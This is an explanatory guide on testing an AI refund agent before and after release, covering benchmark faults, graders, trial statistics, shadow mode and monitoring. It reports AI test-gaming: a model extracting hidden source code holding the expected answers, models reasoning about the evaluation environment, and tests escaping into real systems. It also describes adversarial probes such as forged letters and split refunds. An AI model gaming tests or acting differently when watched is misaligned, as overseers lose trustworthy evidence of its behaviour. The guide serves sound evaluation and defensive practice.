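A voluntary guide probably works best where a company's mistakes hurt the company itself. A shop has good reason to cap its refunds even if no law requires it. It has much less reason to look for refunds it wrongly refused, since refusing them saves it money, and a data leak mostly harms its customers. For wrong refusals and data leaks, existing consumer and data protection law matters more than IMDA's advice.

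Singapore is also trying to make compliance easier to check. On 14 October, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). It also released a kit for testing agents, which builds on the framework, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. A business customer or insurer could ask for a report from an accredited tester. In finance, The Business Times' *How human should an AI agent seem?* mentions that the country's central bank released its own guidelines on AI risk the same month. Banks have more reason than shops to follow these guidelines because the central bank supervises them.

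### Evidence that companies use the framework

Version 1.5 includes 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, including Google, Tencent and the Singaporean bank OCBC. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy. Simple agents go through a quick review, while agents at the highest levels must wait until software can enforce the company's policies as they run.

These cases show that organisations can put such limits into practice, but they are weaker evidence that the framework led them to do so or that the limits prevent harm. The organisations supplied the accounts themselves. Dayos reports that its support agent saves $121,000 a year in software licences but gives no error rate for the 60% of requests the agent handles without an engineer. GovTech began its cautious rollout of coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework existed.

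## Testing an agent before and after release

The payment cap keeps the refund agent from paying out more than $2,000 a day on its own, but the agent could still pay the wrong customers. The shop has to test for that, first on a copy of its systems and then for as long as the agent runs. The nine stages below start with the cheapest tests, so that the agent deals with real customers only after the shop has tested everything it can without them.

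A mistake here means a wrong refund or a wrong refusal. A forbidden action is one the shop never accepts, such as revealing another customer's order or confirming a refund that didn't go out. The thresholds are assumptions for a shop that receives 1,000 requests a day and can accept mistakes in about 2% of them.

| Stage | Pass condition | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cases from real requests | Two employees independently agree on the right result for all 300 cases | Rewrite or drop the disputed cases |
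| 2. Database and reply | At least 291 of 300 cases right | Correct the instructions or tools, then repeat with fresh cases |
| 3. Repeated runs | At least 85 of 100 cases right in all five runs | Clarify the rule or give that kind of case to employees, then return to stage 2 |
| 4. Paraphrases | Success rate at most 3 points lower than with the original wording | Return to stage 2 |
| 5. Injected faults | No double payment or false confirmation in 100 runs | Repair the tool or the instructions, then return to stage 2 |
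| 6. Forbidden actions | None in 300 different attempts to provoke one | Return to stage 2 |
| 7. Shadow mode | No forbidden action in 3,000 live requests, and no more mistakes than employees make | Return to stage 6 for a forbidden action, or to stage 2 for too many mistakes |
| 8. Release to 5% of customers | No forbidden action and at most 21 mistakes in 700 requests | Return to shadow mode |
| 9. Monitoring | No forbidden action, and fewer than four mistakes in a daily sample of 50 | Return to 5% of customers, or stop the agent after a forbidden action |

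### Cases from real requests

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Early changes to an agent usually have effects large enough to detect with that many tasks. A business without an agent can find such cases in its support queue, among the requests that employees got wrong or customers complained about.

For stage 2, the shop needs more cases, and it should draw them at random from past requests so that the score reflects the requests it usually gets. With the mix assumed earlier, 300 cases would include about 150 small refunds, 30 large ones and 120 requests that end without a refund. The test needs the last group because an agent could otherwise pass by refunding everyone. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search, where testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce one that searches for almost everything.

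Harder test cases belong in a separate set. Albayaydh and colleagues describe two weaknesses worth testing. In one travel-planning benchmark, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. In another study, web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks followed a long history. Both results involve older models, so they are more useful for choosing cases than for predicting failures. For a shop, such a case might be a customer who bought three items with a discount code and a gift card, has already exchanged one, and, twenty messages into the conversation, asks about returning another.

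### Why the cases need checking too

Professional benchmark builders often get their test cases wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, and others contained the wrong passenger details. Some tasks asked for changes to flights on dates that had already passed.

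Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon published the audit in *SABER* (2025). They estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. In one kind of faulty retail task, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. Sierra, the company that made the benchmark, has since corrected many of the tasks. Faulty answer keys also distort measures of calibration, because an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably once they removed the faulty tasks.

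Coding benchmarks have the same problem. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI had picked tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, so the other tasks probably contain fewer faults, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

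OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but then audited that one too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. In some of these tasks, the tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The best model had scored 80.3%, but only roughly 70% of the tasks were sound, so it must have passed some broken ones.

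The shop can avoid many of these errors by having two employees decide each case separately, with only the information the agent will get. One of them should then work through the case in the test system to confirm that the right answer passes. If the agent fails a case in every one of many runs, the case itself may be at fault. Anthropic considers this a likelier sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. The shop should also review a few of the agent's successes, because people are unlikely to report a test that is too easy.

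OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some SWE-bench Verified tasks or solutions. A shop's private conversations are less likely to be in a model's training data. But the shop can still fit its agent to the saved cases, so stage 2 requires new ones after each correction.

### Checking the database and the reply

Every run should start from an identical copy of the database. If a refund from the previous run is still there, the agent may correctly refuse to pay again, and the test will count that as a failure. Leftover data can also help an agent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the history of earlier attempts.

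After the run, ordinary code checks that the agent refunded the right amount to the right payment method for the right order. It should also check that nothing else changed, so that an agent that pays correctly but also closes an unrelated case doesn't pass. The agent's reply must also match what it did. The test fails if the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way when the database has no record of a refund, or that it refused the claim when it paid correctly.

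Employees with limited time to read failed runs should look first at the steps that changed something. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' runs with successful reference runs and found that only 14% to 18% of steps made changes. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. If the agent would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, one extra or missing change would reduce that to about 14%, and one extra or missing lookup would reduce it to about 76%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because the benchmark compares the final database with a target, so an unwanted change nearly always counts as a failure. The finding is still a sensible guide to which steps to read first.

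Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, so the test should check their order only where the shop's policy specifies it.

### Checking a model that grades replies

A second language model can judge whether a reply explains a refusal clearly and accurately, as long as the shop checks the model's judgements against those of its employees.

The shop should measure both the share of bad replies the grader catches and the share of good replies it wrongly rejects, because a high rate of agreement with employees is not enough. If 2% of replies are bad, a grader that approves everything agrees with employees 98% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. Suppose another grader catches 90% of the bad replies and rejects 5% of the good ones. Among 1,000 replies, 20 of them bad, it will flag 18 bad replies and 49 good ones. The reported failure rate will be 6.7% instead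 of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies will be fine.

If 2% of an agent's replies are bad, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four bad ones, too few to measure how often the grader catches them. Employees can add bad replies from earlier versions of the agent or write some themselves. Anthropic suggests letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and grading each quality, such as accuracy or tone, in a separate request.

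Grading errors can be much larger than the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic corrected the faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The scaffold change may explain part of the rise. Nobody would have found the faults without reading the runs.

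### Deciding how to score cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

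METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks largely determine the result. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

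A simple success rate changes much less. Suppose the refund agent handles 270 of 300 cases correctly, fails 18 and passes 12 by finding the answer key. Its score is 90% if the shop counts the 12 as failures, and about 94% if it counts them as successes or leaves them out. The shop should choose the rule before it sees the results, and counting them as failures is safest because customers' requests come without an answer key. It should also report the number of such runs separately and close the loophole before the next test.

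METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. Models may act differently when they recognise a test, so an agent that does well on a copy of the shop's systems still needs to be tested on real requests in the later stages.

### Repeated runs, paraphrases and faults

In stage 3, the agent handles 100 of the cases five times each. If every run of every case independently has a 98% chance of being right, the agent would get about 90 cases right in all five runs (0.98⁵ = 0.904). The limit of 85 allows for some chance variation. Five runs will still miss many occasional failures, because a case that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing all five.

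The agent then handles five rewordings of each of the same 100 cases. Princeton had a model write its paraphrases, but a shop can take many of them from old messages in which customers made the same request in different words. An employee should check that each rewording still calls for the same result. A customer who writes "it doesn't fit, I want my money back" is asking for a refund, but one who writes "it doesn't fit, what can you do?" might prefer an exchange.

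Injected faults show what the agent does when the shop's own systems fail. Few of the faults in the Princeton test reached the agent, so this shop forces one in every run. In 100 runs, it can try five kinds of fault 20 times each:

- The order lookup times out.
- The delivery date is missing.
- The return status is out of date.
- The payment service refuses the request.
- The payment service sends the money, but its confirmation never arrives.

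The most dangerous fault is a payment that goes through without the agent seeing a confirmation, because the agent may reasonably try again. The payment service can prevent a double payment by giving each returned item a fixed reference number and accepting only one payment per number. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments with faults in network traffic in which reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model. The test should therefore include the real payment software, connected to a dummy account.

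After two tool failures in a row, the agent should hand the case to an employee, as the escalation rules require. It must not tell the customer that the refund has gone out unless the service has confirmed it.

### How much 300 clean trials prove

In stage 6, testers try to get the agent to take forbidden actions. They ask about a neighbour's order, upload a forged letter from head office, or press the agent to split a $120 refund into three payments, each below the approval limit. If the agent attempts a forbidden action, that counts as a failure even if the payment service blocks it, because the attempt shows what the agent would do without the block.

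The blocks are easier to test. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, so a few requests near the limits are enough. The service should accept a $50 refund and refuse one of $50.01. If the agent has already paid out $1,960 and two $30 requests arrive together, the service should pay only one.

The model's behaviour varies, so the number of trials matters. If the chance of a forbidden action in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

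(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean independent trials | Upper bound | Forbidden actions still possible at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

300 clean trials can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly ten forbidden actions a day, though the true rate may be far lower. If one forbidden action occurs in the test, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 4,700 trials to get it back to 0.1%.

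A strict test also rejects good agents. If an agent's true rate of forbidden actions is 0.05%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without one. Repeating the test until the agent passes would defeat the test's purpose, because an agent with a rate above 0.1% would also eventually pass by chance. After a failure, the shop should find and correct the cause before testing again.

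### Why repeated or similar cases count for less

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. If the shop runs 30 cases ten times each, it has 300 trials but may learn little more than it would from running each case once. An agent that correctly refuses one forged letter ten times might still accept a different forgery.

Survey researchers use a standard formula for such groups:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

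Here m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With 300 trials, ten runs per case and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials is about 55 and the bound is about 5.5% instead of 1%. If every run of a case gives the same result, the effective number is 30 and the bound is 10%.

The shop can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every run has the same result. It is then safest to count each case once. Different cases can also be too similar, for example when a model writes 300 versions of the same trick. Testers should vary the trick, the product, the customer's story and the length of the conversation, and several people should write the cases.

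The bound also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Most customers don't forge letters, so the rate on an ordinary day may be much lower than in stage 6. It could be higher for a while if customers share a trick the testers hadn't thought of.

### Limits for the test environment

In 2026, tests at several AI laboratories reached real systems outside the test environment. A test therefore needs its own limits and monitoring, especially when it is meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend controls including isolated environments, network access that is closed by default, a list of permitted targets and a way to stop the test.

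The refund agent should be tested with invented customers, a payment account with no money in it and email that can't leave the test system. The environment must not contain working credentials for the live shop, including forgotten ones in old files. If the agent tries to contact any other system, someone should receive an alert and have the authority to end the test immediately. At night, the software should also stop the test automatically when there is an alert.

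### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent works on live requests while employees still make every decision. The agent can read the customer's order, but its refund requests go to a dummy payment tool that only records them, and its replies go to a log instead of to the customer.

Shadow mode is an easy source of varied cases. The shop receives 3,000 requests in three days, but it's better to sample that many over two weeks, at a little over 200 a day. The sample will then include weekends and perhaps a sale, and a single faulty product will account for fewer of the requests.

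Software compares the agent's decisions with those of the employees. If they disagree on 5% of the requests, a supervisor has 150 cases to examine, which takes 7.5 hours at three minutes each. The supervisor shouldn't know which decision came from the agent, because some of the mistakes will be the employees'. The agent and an employee can also make the same mistake, so the supervisor should read a random sample of the cases where they agree.

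If the checks find no forbidden actions across the 3,000 requests, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is 0.1% if the checks catch every one, and 0.125% if they catch 80%.

Shadow mode can't test a whole conversation well, because the customer replies to the employee's messages and never sees the agent's. If the agent asks for a photograph of the damage and the employee doesn't, nobody knows what the customer would have sent, so the comparison should stop there or cover only the next step.

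### Release to a small share of customers

The agent now starts answering 5% of customers, or about 50 requests a day. Software should choose these customers at random and keep each of them with the agent, so that nobody gets one answer from the agent and another from an employee. On a typical day, these customers need 25 small refunds totaling about $500, so a daily refund cap of $600 is enough for this stage.

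An employee reads every case at the end of the day, which takes about two and a half hours. The test covers 700 requests in two weeks. At the accepted rate of 2%, the agent would make 14 mistakes on average, and the limit is again set higher, at 21, to allow for bad luck. Even if the agent took no forbidden actions in those 700 requests, the upper bound on the rate of such actions would still be about 0.4%, so this stage doesn't replace the larger test in shadow mode. It is useful mainly because customers can respond to the agent.

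The shop can also compare the two groups of customers, for example by how many appeal, write again within a week or give up halfway through. Anthropic notes that such A/B tests measure real outcomes but can take days or weeks to give a clear result. If 2% of customers normally appeal, a doubling would probably be visible in 700 requests, but a rise to 2.5% would add only three or four appeals.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production. Setting them early matters because a manager who has already announced the launch will find it hard to treat 22 mistakes as a failure. If the agent passes, the shop can raise the agent's share from 5% to 20%, then 50%, then 100%, with at least a week at each level. A fault that appears only when the agent is busy, such as two copies mishandling a shared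 payment limit, may not show up at 5%.

### Monitoring after release

After full release, employees check a random sample of 50 requests a day, and four or more mistakes in a sample trigger an alarm. If the agent normally gets 2% of requests wrong, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every eight weeks, which is tolerable. If the error rate suddenly rose to 10%, the first day's sample would have a 75% chance of triggering the alarm. If the rate only doubled to 4%, the alarm would take about a week on average. A second rule, based on the total number of mistakes in the past month's samples, would detect slow changes better.

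Customer complaints are an unreliable substitute for testing. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse and skewed towards severe problems. Feedback on refunds is also skewed towards underpayments, because customers who receive too little complain far more often than those who receive too much.

Some figures can cover every request, such as the share of refusals, handovers to employees and tool errors. A sudden change in these figures can help employees decide where to look, though it doesn't prove that the agent is making mistakes. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend stricter responses for more severe risks, from extra logging to pausing, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. The shop might check a larger sample the day after an unusual number of handovers, but it should stop the agent if even one address leaks.

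Mistakes should be counted as a share of requests, because twenty mistakes in a week with 7,000 requests is twice the error rate of twenty in a week with 14,000. Mistakes also come in groups, for example when one faulty product page misleads the agent fifty times. Pan, Hong and Xie give an example from tests of self-driving cars in California between 2017 and 2019. The rate at which Waymo's cars left autonomous mode seemed to fall slightly, but the monthly figures varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Once the analysis allowed for this, the decline could no longer be distinguished from no change. Similarly, one good week after a shop corrects its agent is weak evidence that the correction worked.

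Every confirmed mistake becomes a new test case. Once the agent has learned to handle a case, developers move it into a regression suite, a set of tests that the agent should pass nearly every time. A drop in the pass rate means that something has broken.

### Why a new model needs a full retest

Test results apply only to the exact system the shop tested. Pan, Hong and Xie say that any change to a model, instruction, policy or tool requires retesting the affected parts. If the shop rewords its greeting, it can probably repeat only stage 2. A new model may affect every decision the agent makes, so the shop can't tell in advance which results still hold. For example, the 3,000 clean requests from shadow mode don't show how often the new model will take a forbidden action.

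Even when a new model matches or beats the old one's score, the shop should compare them case by case and read every run in which the new model fails and the old one succeeded. Suppose both get 291 of 300 cases right. If they fail on entirely different cases, the upgrade has introduced nine new mistakes, some of which could be worse than the old ones.

A higher score may also come from a fault in the test. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post by a company that sells testing tools, describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, compared a newer model with an older one. The newer model scored much higher, but when he read the runs, he found that it tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared after he repaired the fault.

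Most of the retest is cheap once the test cases exist. Stages 2 to 6 take 1,700 runs, which cost $850 at $0.50 each. Anthropic reports that teams with such tests can move to a new model in days, while teams without them need weeks. The shop should still repeat shadow mode and the release to 5% of customers, with the old model serving everyone else in the meantime.

If the provider offers a fixed version of its model, the shop should use it and choose when to upgrade. Otherwise, the shop can run the regression suite every night to have a chance of noticing an unannounced change before many customers do.
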